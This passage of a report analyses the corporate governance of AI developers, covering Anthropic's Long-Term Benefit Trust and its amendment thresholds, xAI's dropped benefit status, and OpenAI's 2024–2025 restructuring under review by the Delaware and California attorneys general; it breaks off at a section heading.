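A charity with power over the company could have done that as well, but the founders wanted something closer to an ordinary company. They believed that useful safety research requires the most advanced models, that such models require a great deal of money, and that a firm which falls behind loses its influence over how the rest of the industry behaves. Morley and colleagues go further, saying the founders thought safety and commercial success went hand in hand. The founders therefore needed investors and had to offer them something. Unlike OpenAI's investors, who had no vote on the board, holders of Anthropic's voting stock would always elect some of the directors, and all the directors, including the Trust's, would owe duties to stockholders.

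The founders owned stock and were running a company under competitive pressure. Israel told TIME that having the best model on the market early brings a clear economic advantage, but that the longer safety researchers test a finished model, the surer they can be about releasing it. He said the company did not want to be "railroaded" into launching something it wasn't sure was safe. Jack Clark, one of the founders, said more bluntly in 2023 that the incentives of corporations, including Anthropic, were badly warped. If the founders expected such pressure to affect their own judgment, they had good reason to let people without stock choose most of the board. They later departed from this reasoning in part when Anthropic planned, in 2026, a special share giving its founders a majority of the general stockholder vote, though not the vote for the Trust's directors.

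The founders did not expect the Trust to get involved in ordinary business. Anthropic wrote that the Trust would deal mainly with extreme events and long-range questions. For example, it might make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against theft by foreign states, before trying to be first to market. The Trust would do this by choosing directors. Neither Anthropic nor the lawyers described any power for the trustees to stop a release themselves.

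During the crisis at OpenAI, investors and clients asked Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. One of his reasons was that the Trust's directors, unlike OpenAI's, owe duties to stockholders. TIME concluded that the Trust's directors probably could not do anything as drastic as dismissing Altman, and that in practice they would face much the same incentives as the rest of the board.

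Israel was right about November 2023, when the Trust did not have the votes, but his argument is weaker for a board on which the Trust has elected three of the five directors. Choosing the chief executive is a board's most basic power, and three directors who dismissed one after carefully investigating a safety failure would probably be protected by the safe harbor for PBC directors. The pressure that defeated OpenAI's board would be more likely than legal risk to stop them. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes Altman's return to a powerful investor that was also a supplier and to a workforce the company could not replace. It leaves open whether Anthropic will keep to its mission.

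The design did not address that kind of pressure. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that Anthropic's overriding priority was to keep up at the frontier. He suspected that when the money ran out, its directors would see a deal with a large technology company as their duty. He thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, but that no corporate structure was adequate for the job.

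### The failsafe

The designers also left a way to undo their work. The trust agreement, the certificate and the main contracts between the Trust and Anthropic share one set of rules for changes that could materially alter the Trust or its rights. Morley and colleagues list three routes:

- The trustees and the stockholders both consent.
- The trustees and the directors both consent, but only until the Trust can elect a majority of the board.
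- A supermajority of stockholders decides alone.

The time limit on the second route presumably protects the stockholders. Without it, once the trustees could choose most of the board, they could have picked directors willing to sign whatever the trustees proposed, and the investors would have had no say.

The third route is the "failsafe". Anthropic argued, fairly persuasively, that such an untested structure was unlikely to be right the first time, and that if only the trustees could agree to a repair, the company would be stuck with any mistake for as long as they refused. It admitted that the failsafe conflicted with its aim of stopping people from getting around the Trust when the stakes were high. As a compromise, it made the required supermajority grow as the Trust gained seats, reasoning that there would be less left to fix and more to lose. Readers of the certificate later learned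 that the requirement could reach 85 percent of the vote.

Morley and colleagues gave a different reason for the clause, describing it as a safeguard for stockholders "against the actions of the Voting Trustees". That purpose is much broader than repairing mistakes. A repair clause could be limited to deadlock or misconduct, or could expire after a few years, but a clause that protects investors from the trustees' decisions has to be available when the two sides disagree about something important, such as whether to hold back a profitable model. Neither description mentions any grounds that stockholders would have to show before using the clause.

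Suppose three directors elected by the Trust vote to delay a model, and investors strongly object. To use the failsafe, the investors would have to assemble the supermajority, strip the Trust of its powers and elect new directors, who could then reverse the decision. That would be slow and public, and it would fail if holders of enough voting stock sided with the Trust. But the trustees would know about the failsafe when they chose directors, and might choose people less willing to defy investors.

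Who held the votes therefore mattered as much as the percentage required. Amazon and Google had invested about $6 billion in Anthropic by May 2024, but Israel told TIME that they could not force a change because they owned no voting shares and would not count toward the supermajority. He said the Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought, was also non-voting.

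Before he had seen the certificate, Stein-Perlman objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Others saw the clause letting a supermajority of investors end the arrangement as a strength. Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's model over OpenAI's and identified this clause as the key difference, but held that the model had not resolved the tension between mission and money. The two views are compatible, because a failsafe makes it less likely that five unaccountable people will wreck a company but also makes the Trust a less certain check on the investors.

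### What outsiders could read in late 2023

At the end of 2023, the public had three descriptions of the Trust: Anthropic's announcement, the lawyers' article, and a long magazine feature written with the company's cooperation. They agreed on the main points, but all three relied on people who had built the structure or worked for the company. Anyone could have paid for a copy of the certificate on file in Delaware, but Stein-Perlman did not obtain and discuss it until June 2024.

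The trust agreement remained private, so outsiders could not check the trustees' duties, the limits on whom they could appoint, or the terms on which stockholders could enforce the Trust. The contract governing the trustees' access to information was also private, as was a voting agreement that, according to loops, might bind the Trust to elect directors in certain ways.

The certificate could not fill these gaps. When loops reviewed the current version in early October 2026, it contained no provision for other stockholders to override the Trust, so loops inferred that the mechanism had to be in the unpublished agreement. Anthropic released the trust agreement on 26 October 2026, more than three years after announcing the Trust. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among the 33 exhibits to the company's stock market filing.

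## What charters ordered from state registries showed, 2024 to 2025

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch bought Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from Delaware in June 2024, a few weeks after he publicly suggested that the Trust might have no real power. A search of Nevada's records showed that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had dropped its benefit status without announcing it.

### The case that the Trust might be powerless

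In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published in May 2024, Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how many votes stockholders needed to override the trustees, or who held those votes. He treated this as evidence that the Trust might be weak, arguing that publishing the required percentage would do Anthropic very little harm unless it made the Trust look weak. He accepted that some other group might need power over the Trust in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate.

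One reader, Zachary Brown, replied that the details might instead be embarrassing because the Trust was strong, which could make Anthropic look like the next company to have a board crisis, six months after OpenAI's. Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic already boasted of the Trust's independence, and quoted Dario Amodei's remark that it horrified some investors. Brown also expected the major investors to know the terms already, which weakens his explanation, since they were the people most likely to be alarmed.

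Another commenter, Cullen, thought "powerless" was a huge overstatement. He would use the word only if investors could trivially stop the Trust from overriding their financial interests, for example by a simple majority vote, and he put the chance of that below 5 percent. When another commenter, Larks, asked whether OpenAI's board had been powerless to remove Sam Altman, Cullen said no, arguing that the directors had the formal power and might have succeeded in slightly different circumstances. A certificate could help settle how many votes investors needed, but it had no bearing on Larks's worry about pressure from staff and suppliers.

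Anthropic did not join the discussion. Habryka, who had often asked its employees about company commitments, said in the same thread that employees were not allowed to clarify them. Stein-Perlman heard from one employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who expected the company to publish more about its governance. Anthropic released the trust agreement more than two years later.

### The votes needed to change the Trust

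The certificate contained the missing percentages. Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that an amendment changing the Trust's rights had to meet a "Transfer Approval Threshold", which stockholders could do in either of two ways. The requirements rose in November 2025, a year after the Trust became entitled to elect three of the five directors.

| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
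|---|---|---|
| Class by class | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, a majority of the Series A stock and a majority of the other voting preferred stock | At least 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| All votes together | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Investors usually buy preferred stock, while founders and employees usually hold common stock. Neither route counted non-voting preferred stock, and the 75 and 85 percent totals also excluded any votes attached to the Trust's own Class T stock.

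These numbers fit poorly with Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which had described large and rising supermajorities. Until November 2025 the class route required only bare majorities of three groups. The increase also came a year after the last step in the Trust's phase-in. Stein-Perlman called the announcement "odd and misleading" if it referred to these clauses, but said it might have described the trust agreement instead.

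The certificate also required at least 75 percent of the board to approve any change to the article on Class T stock or the article on amendments. On a full board of five, that means four directors, so any two could block a change. Three directors chosen by the Trust could therefore block a change even if one of them supported it. But when Stein-Perlman read the certificate, the board had only four members, and the Trust had chosen just one of them, Jay Kreps. If the rule counted only serving directors, the other three made up 75 percent of the board and could have approved an amendment without him.

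Two further clauses seemed to make the Trust much safer. As Stein-Perlman read them, the Class T stock would exist forever unless the Trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not take away its holder's powers while it existed. On that reading, stockholders could never use the certificate to disempower the Trust without its consent, and it is hard to see what the threshold was for. He said the reading "seems crazy", suspected that he had misunderstood, and set it aside.

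The override may have worked through the trust agreement. The word "transfer" suggests this, because moving the Class T stock to a new holder would take away the trustees' power without changing the stock's rights. In 2026, loops came to the same conclusion, but nobody could confirm it from the certificate alone.

### Who could reach 85 percent

Stein-Perlman tried to work out from public information who held the votes but gave up, partly because some Series C shares carried votes and others did not. To see why it matters who holds the votes, suppose a company with Anthropic's later thresholds has 100 votes, and each group below votes as a block.

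| Holder | Votes | Can block the 85% route alone | Can block the class route alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Series A investors | 12 | No | Yes |
| One large later investor | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Other later investors | 14 | No | Yes |
| Employees with common stock | 18 | Yes | No |

A coalition needs 85 of the 100 votes, so it can be missing at most 15. It can succeed without the Series A investors, because everyone else together has 88 votes. The founders and all the investors together have only 82, so they need at least three votes from employees.

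They could avoid asking the employees by voting class by class. This requires 30 of the founders' 40 votes, 6 of the 12 Series A votes and 22.5 of the later investors' 30 votes, a total of 58.5. The employees, with 18 votes, can block the 85 percent route but can't save the trust, because their stock doesn't count in the class-by-class vote. A veto requires the ability to block both routes, so holding just over 15 percent of the votes isn't always enough. The large investor can block both, since it has 16 votes overall and more than half of the later investors' stock.

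Under the thresholds that applied before November 2025, the class route would have needed just over 41 of the 100 votes. The founders, the Series A investors and the large investor could have supplied those votes by themselves.

The founders can also block both routes, because everyone else together has only 60 votes. Anthropic's certificate implied that outside investors could reach the threshold without founders' votes only if the founders held 15 percent of the voting power or less. The trustees were therefore in greater danger from a dispute in which the founders and the investors were on the same side.

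Until November 2025, Stein-Perlman thought the threshold was "pretty low", but after studying the shareholdings he tentatively called it "super reasonable". His earlier fear that Amazon and Google could outvote the Trust also weakened, because neither owned voting shares. But shares can change hands, and he would have preferred the Trust to get notice of any transfer carrying 2 percent of the votes, rather than only those carrying half.

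### A limit on the Trust's majority

A later version of the certificate, from March 2025, limited the Trust differently. While certain preferred stockholders could elect a director, some board decisions might need either that director's vote or the votes of at least 61 percent of the serving directors. Three of five directors are only 60 percent, so the Trust's three directors could not win those decisions without the vote of the investors' director or another director.

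The certificate left the list of decisions to a private Investors' Rights Agreement. If the list covered only matters such as borrowing, the clause would have little effect on safety. If it included dismissing the chief executive, the Trust could elect a majority of the board and those directors could still lack the votes to dismiss the chief executive. The reader who paid Delaware $60 for this version thought the second possibility plausible and lowered their estimate of the Trust's power.

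The same clause gave the chief executive an extra vote to break ties, unless he had a conflict of interest. A full board of five is unlikely to tie but a board of four easily can, so the trustees' slowness in filling seats could also affect the result of a close vote.

### The objections that remained

After reading the certificate, Stein-Perlman still expected most of the stockholders' power over the Trust to come from the trust agreement. The lawyers' statement that Anthropic and some of its stockholders could "enforce" the Trust particularly worried him, because that sounded to him like an easy way to subvert the Trust.

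Campbell Hutcheson replied in January 2025 that someone must be able to enforce a purpose trust because it has no beneficiaries who could, but did not know whether this included a power to dissolve the Trust. An independent person had already told Stein-Perlman that such clauses were normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. Stein-Perlman was relieved, though he had not verified this. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, guessed that the minimum holding period was meant to deter a corporate raider, who might otherwise buy shares, force out the cautious managers and sell at a profit.

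These replies make the clause look ordinary, but how much it restrains the trustees depends on the rules stockholders can enforce. The trustees' task included stockholders' financial interests, so an investor could argue in court that trustees who ignored returns had broken the terms of the Trust. Even a weak case might put pressure on the trustees.

Stein-Perlman's complaint about late appointments was easier to check. By the end of 2025, the Trust had made fewer appointments than the schedule allowed.

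| Seats the Trust could elect | Date of the right | What the Trust had done by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Autumn 2023 | Elected Kreps, announced in May 2024 |
| 2 of 5 | July 2024 | Elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix |
| 3 of 5 | November 2024 | Had not elected a third director |

When Anthropic (2026) announced a new trustee in January, it credited the Trust with appointing Kreps and Hastings. The third seat was apparently Daniela Amodei's. Under Delaware law a director normally stays in office until someone elects a successor, so the trustees could keep her there by not electing one. She would then serve only as long as they chose, but she was still a founder and an executive, and the Trust's case for independent directors depended on having people who were neither.

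A defender of the Trust argued in a later online debate that it had no date by which it was "supposed to" appoint anyone, and that critics were measuring the delay from the first day it legally could. That is fair for the second and third seats, because Anthropic's four-year promise gave the Trust until September 2027. It is less convincing for the first seat, which the Trust was due to fill in autumn 2023.

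The trustees were also slow to fill their own vacancies, and one of their five seats was still empty in late 2025. Critics worried less about the number of trustees than about their expertise, because after Christiano left they saw no outside specialist in AI safety among the remaining trustees or on the board. The defender replied that Anthropic consulted the trustees about changes to its safety policy and, before releasing a model, sent them reports on its capabilities and safeguards. Such reports would help the trustees judge how well their directors were doing, but did not give the trustees a vote on the release.

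### xAI's dropped benefit status

Musk founded xAI in 2023. It was renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026, five months after merging with his rocket company SpaceX (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), the company's page on the Nevada business register, gives its formation date as 9 March 2023. The page lists articles of incorporation for a for-profit company but does not show whether they state a public benefit, so a reader would have had to open them to find out.

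The public learned of xAI's benefit status in December 2023 from Peterson's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*. A benefit corporation is Nevada's counterpart to Delaware's PBC. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes the company's stated aim, "a material positive impact on society and the environment". This aim was much vaguer than Anthropic's because it did not mention AI. However, Nevada's reporting rule was stricter than Delaware's, since it required an outside assessment every year and a public report.

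xAI had ended its public benefit corporation status by 9 May 2024 and did not restore it after merging with Musk's social network X, according to TipRanks' *Elon Musk's xAI Secretly Changed Its Public Benefit Corporation Status*. It had held the status for at most 14 months. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* noted that the company made the change while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in a court filing against OpenAI.

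Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, found the change in Nevada's records, and CNBC reported it in 2025. The group accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it. The charge has some support, because xAI had apparently never published any of the impact reports. But the filings give no reason for dropping the status, and nobody has shown that xAI treated safety differently afterward.

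The episode is better evidence of how long a benefit clause lasts when no one independent is guarding it. Even while the clause was in force, outsiders could do little to hold xAI to its stated purpose, because Nevada restricts who can sue a benefit corporation, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups* pointed out. Once the owners no longer wanted the clause, they could remove it with a filing they did not have to publicize.

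Anthropic's purpose clause was better protected, though indirectly. Stein-Perlman listed the articles on Class T stock and on amendments as needing the special threshold and 75 percent of the board, but not the article stating Anthropic's public benefit. Unless another clause covered it, changing the mission took only a majority of the board and of the voting stock, which was easier than removing the Trust. But Delaware law requires the board to propose any amendment, so a Trust that had chosen three of the five directors could block a change to the mission if those directors sided with the Trust.

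In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, law professor Lévesque (2026) argues that the leading AI companies put money ahead of mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal form. xAI's filing doesn't prove that, since it records a change of form and not a decision about a product. Her source for Anthropic's mission was a shared online folder of its certificates. Stein-Perlman had put his copies in such a folder, and Willison had used them too. Those copies ran only to 2024, so they can't show later changes, and xAI's change had been on file for about a year or more before the public heard of it. Stein-Perlman had asked Anthropic to commit to announcing major changes to the Trust promptly, which would have spared outsiders from repeatedly buying new copies to check for them.

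## OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control and the attorneys general's response, December 2024 to September 2025

xAI's owners could drop its benefit status with one filing because nobody outside the company had a say. OpenAI's directors could not end nonprofit control as easily, because the nonprofit was a charity and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could take it to court.

### The December 2024 plan

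On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn its for-profit business into a Delaware PBC with ordinary stock. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

The announcement did not specify who would elect the PBC's directors. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, noticed this within a day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). Under Delaware's default rules, stockholders would elect them with one vote per share. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calculates that this was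 about 19 percent of the company at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or 9 percent at the $340 billion valuation then under discussion.

With 19% of the votes, the nonprofit could not have filled any board seats if the other stockholders voted together, and it could not have stopped a majority from changing the PBC's mission. The nonprofit had been running the business through a management company that it wholly owned. Under the plan, the charity's directors would still have chosen their own successors, but the charity would have been only a minority stockholder.

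OpenAI's reasons for the plan were mostly financial. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024, large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also objected that its board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

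Investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 on terms that would convert the money to debt if the company did not become a for-profit business within two years.

These reasons explain the end of the profit caps better than the end of nonprofit control. Not For Private Gain, a group of former employees, academics and advocates, argued in April 2025 that OpenAI had never explained why simpler stock required the nonprofit to give up control. The board could already consider investors' interests whenever that served the mission. OpenAI's decision a month later supports the criticism, because the company kept a form of nonprofit control and still promised everyone ordinary stock.

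### Why two states could object

When a charity accepts money for a declared purpose, the law treats the money as if the donor had restricted it to that purpose. California's courts call this a charitable trust, even if nobody signed a trust agreement. A charity that raises $10 million to protect a river can sell land at a fair price, but it can't give the proceeds to a hospital. OpenAI's certificate dedicated all its property to its purpose, so the dispute over the plan was whether the charity would still be using its assets for that purpose.

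The leading case in Delaware is *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 decision of the state's supreme court. Not For Private Gain relied on it for the rules that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose, and that a transaction that clearly threatens the purpose does not bind the charity even if disinterested directors approved it.

California's authority was less obvious, because the state of incorporation normally governs a corporation's internal affairs, such as its bylaws and board meetings. In the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition of California groups argued that this rule does not apply when another state has a closer connection to the matter, and that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California. State law also lets California's attorney general make people testify under oath and hand over documents.

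OpenAI (2025) supplied the facts behind both states' claims in an April 2025 court filing, which described its nonprofit as a Delaware corporation registered in California, with its principal place of business there. OpenAI declined to argue about the limits of California's authority while cooperating with both attorneys general, so no court ruled on those limits.

The attorneys general's leverage was the threat of a lawsuit. Even a suit that OpenAI eventually won might have run past the investors' deadline.

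### The first letters and court filings

Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after reports of the plan but before OpenAI announced it. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) quotes her letter to the company's lawyers, which asked for a chance to review the terms before any deal closed. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, responded that the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive "full value for its current stake", but he did not promise that it would keep control.

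California's first known letter followed on 6 December. According to The Markup (2025), a deputy attorney general, Christopher Lamerdin, cited the dedication clause and asked about past and planned asset transfers, the restructuring plan and the assets' value. He requested an answer by 8 January. When CalMatters asked whether OpenAI had replied, the office declined to comment on an ongoing investigation, according to a report in Local News Matters.

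The public saw only part of this exchange. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta said his investigation had lasted a year and a half. That would date its start to about April 2024, eight months before Lamerdin's letter.

Elon Musk had asked a federal judge to block the restructuring while his lawsuit continued. On 30 December 2024, Delaware Attorney General Jennings filed a brief in the case as a friend of the court (an outsider who offers information or argument). She disclosed in it that she was investigating the plan, as Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported. The advocacy group Encode (2024) supported Musk's request, arguing that removing nonprofit control would undermine OpenAI's binding commitments to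 the public.

Musk's lawyers welcomed Delaware's interest but complained that it came too late, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). California had also known about the 2019 restructuring since November 2020, when OpenAI reported it to the attorney general's office.

Musk also applied for relator status, which would have let him sue on California's behalf, but Bonta's office refused in April 2025. *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that the office found he had not shown a benefit to the public and that he appeared to want the charity's assets for his own purposes. Two months earlier, he had led a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI. The refusal concerned Musk's suitability to sue for the state and did not settle whether the restructuring was lawful. Musk lost his own lawsuit in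 2026.

### Two cases against the plan

More than 50 California labor and nonprofit organizations signed the 9 April 2025 petition to Bonta, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. The coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, followed a model from the 1990s, when California regulators made nonprofit health providers that became companies fund independent foundations with the full value of their charitable assets. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, determine the value of OpenAI's charitable assets and move them to independent nonprofits.

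The petitioners did not trust the existing board to guard the assets. They noted that it had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then had to take him back, and that it had removed the open-source commitment from the certificate. In their view, assets donated before that change could not lawfully be used for the new purpose.

Eight days later, Not For Private Gain, a letter to both attorneys general, argued that the nonprofit should keep control of the business and that no price could compensate it for giving that up. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and they argued that control of a leading AI developer served that purpose in a way money could not, because nobody could buy equivalent influence elsewhere. They also objected that OpenAI proposed to spend the money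 on health care, education and science, which are good causes but not the purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other work.

They found a precedent in Pennsylvania, where the attorney general sued in 2002 to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in Hershey Foods. The court thought even a premium for control would be inadequate. The decision does not bind Delaware or California, but it shows that a court can treat control of a company as a charitable asset that a fair price does not replace.

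Their other main argument was that the mission would be harder to enforce in a PBC. The attorneys general can sue a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose, but a PBC's directors owe the public no such duty. Only stockholders with a significant stake can sue over how the directors balance the mission against profit, and most of those stockholders would want more profit. Not For Private Gain (2025) noted in a second letter that there was no reported case of stockholders enforcing a Delaware PBC's mission.

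The signatories also quoted earlier statements by OpenAI's leaders to argue against the plan. When asked in 2019 why OpenAI had not become a PBC, Greg Brockman replied that it needed to "custom-write rules", including full control by the nonprofit. In May 2023, Altman told the Senate that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. The signatories asked what had changed by September 2024.

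OpenAI answered that its competitors had changed. Its Charter states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society, and a nonprofit that controls a failing business would have little influence over AGI. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that humanity is better off if OpenAI reaches AGI before its competitors. Not For Private Gain replied that nonprofit control was the main reason to believe this, and cited OpenAI's recent conduct, including hurried safety tests and an unkept promise to give a safety team 20 percent of its computing power.

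Those examples can support either side, because they all happened under nonprofit control. The signatories responded that the remedy for a broken commitment is to enforce it. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* was more pessimistic, arguing that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. If so, an independent charity with a great deal of money would be worth more to the public than a board whose control was only formal. The choice between the coalition's remedy and Not For Private Gain's therefore depends on whether the board could regain the authority it lost that month.

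### The May 2025 reversal

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. The business would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it and be a large stockholder. Taylor wrote that the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and holding a "constructive dialogue" with both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice later said the change followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

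The officials' influence is the best-supported explanation, since both sides described it, though neither has published a letter demanding that the nonprofit keep control. OpenAI also had reason to speak well of two officials who could still sue, and it may have had its own motive for keeping the nonprofit in control. In February, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could have helped OpenAI resist Musk's bid.

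OpenAI dropped the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

*Not For Private Gain* responded within a week that choosing directors gives much less control than managing the business. The table compares the arrangements, using Delaware's default rules where OpenAI had not given details.

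| | From 2019 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the business's leaders | The nonprofit, through its management company | Stockholders | The nonprofit |
| What those leaders had to put first | The mission, ahead of profit | Nothing: they balanced the mission with other interests | The same as in December |
| Caps on investors' profits | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
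| What the attorneys general could oversee | The nonprofit and, through it, the business | The nonprofit only | The nonprofit, including how it used its votes |

A director chosen by the nonprofit would have the same legal duties as one chosen by investors. Not For Private Gain overstated the problem when it argued that such a director might conclude that these duties required her to put profit first, and that if the nonprofit dismissed her, her replacement might have to conclude the same. Delaware's safe harbor for PBC directors protects most informed and disinterested decisions, so the replacement could usually favor the mission. But a later director would be equally free to favor profit, and the attorneys general could not sue her for it.

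The group proposed that the PBC's certificate of incorporation put the mission ahead of profit, as the operating agreement of OpenAI's existing company already did. It also wanted the nonprofit to keep its powers over the business or, if that wasn't possible, wanted an independent body to enforce the mission.

OpenAI's lawyers replied to the California coalition on 15 May in a 13-page letter to Bonta. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) was more specific about votes than anything the company had announced. The nonprofit would have "sole power to appoint PBC directors" and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The PBC would also need its consent to change the mission or sell the company. Press reports had left it unclear whether the nonprofit could remove directors, and the response settled this. However, "sole" applied only to appointments, and the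 final terms in October let other stockholders remove some directors too.

The lawyers argued that nobody had diverted anything held in charitable trust. They said the charity's main assets were its financial interests in the for-profit, which it had received in 2019 in exchange for other assets at an independently assessed fair value. They added that nonprofits often control businesses, just as the Mozilla Foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser, and that the health-care cases of the 1990s rested on a statute that did not cover OpenAI.

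If the valuation was sound, this was a reasonable answer to the charge that money had gone missing. It did not address Not For Private Gain's argument that control was itself the valuable asset, though by then OpenAI had withdrawn its plan to end nonprofit control.

The letter is good evidence of what OpenAI was willing to promise a regulator, but weaker evidence of other facts. The lawyers said it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work, but when the coalition made that claim, it fairly described the December plan. They also described xAI as a public benefit corporation a year after it had given up that status. And they acknowledged that details of the new structure "remain to be determined", so there was no PBC certificate that Bonta or anyone else could check the promised votes against.

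### The joint letter on safety

By September 2025 both offices were still reviewing the new plan. Jennings had hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyze it. In the first week of September, the two offices met OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington, Delaware. They then sent the company a warning about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, as WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reported.

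Jennings and Bonta sent the 5 September letter to OpenAI's board after reports linked chatbots to the deaths of young people. They wrote that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce this, according to MLex (2025). Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much Chatter?*, add that the officials asserted their right to review the restructuring because OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California.

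In this letter, the attorneys general treated product safety as part of the charity's purpose, while their earlier published letters had been about assets. If a court agreed, a nonprofit board that let its business release a dangerous model could be breaching its duty, and either attorney general could sue. The states would then have some influence over safety decisions without a board seat or a veto.

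No court had ruled on that theory, and it would apply to the business only through the nonprofit. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit's directors could have replied that they had no power to stop a release. The attorneys general therefore had reason to care about the nonprofit's powers as well as the value of its shares.

Later that month, Bonta said he was "encouraged" after speaking with Altman about harm to children, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). His remark suggests that OpenAI took the officials' concerns seriously, but it does not show whether Altman, the nonprofit's board or a committee would have made the final decision if they had disagreed about holding back a model. The officials set written terms on that question in October, when they agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

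## Who appoints OpenAI's board under the October 2025 agreements

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation alone has the power to appoint the corporation's directors, according to an agreement with California, a statement by Delaware's attorney general and the corporation's certificate of incorporation. The certificate also lets other stockholders remove some directors, a provision that is missing from several summaries of the deal.

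### Three documents side by side

An official in Bonta's office and one of OpenAI's lawyers signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract dated 27 October. Jennings issued Delaware's Statement of No Objection the next day. Delaware approved a 30-page certificate for OpenAI Group at 8:07 that morning, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a blog post by a firm that sets up companies.

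| | California memorandum | Delaware's Statement | OpenAI Group's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Contract between the state and OpenAI | The attorney general's own statement, resting on OpenAI's commitments | Charter on file with Delaware |
| Who appoints directors | The Foundation alone | The Foundation alone | The Foundation alone |
| Who can remove them | The Foundation, though not necessarily it alone | The same | The Foundation and, within limits, other stockholders |

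The two states coordinated their reviews, and most of their terms match. In its November 2025 assessment, Not For Private Gain pairs 17 of Delaware's paragraphs with counterparts in California's memorandum.

The California and Delaware documents differ mainly in legal form and in what California obtained for itself. OpenAI signed California's document, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. California also got a promise that the Foundation and the company would keep their headquarters there, which is not among the commitments listed by the Delaware attorney general. That promise is subject to the Foundation board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' legal duties. According to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California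 if the restructuring failed.

Both states also required the company to adopt the OpenAI Charter, including its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain points out, however, that the promise isn't in the certificate, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

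### What the Class N stock does

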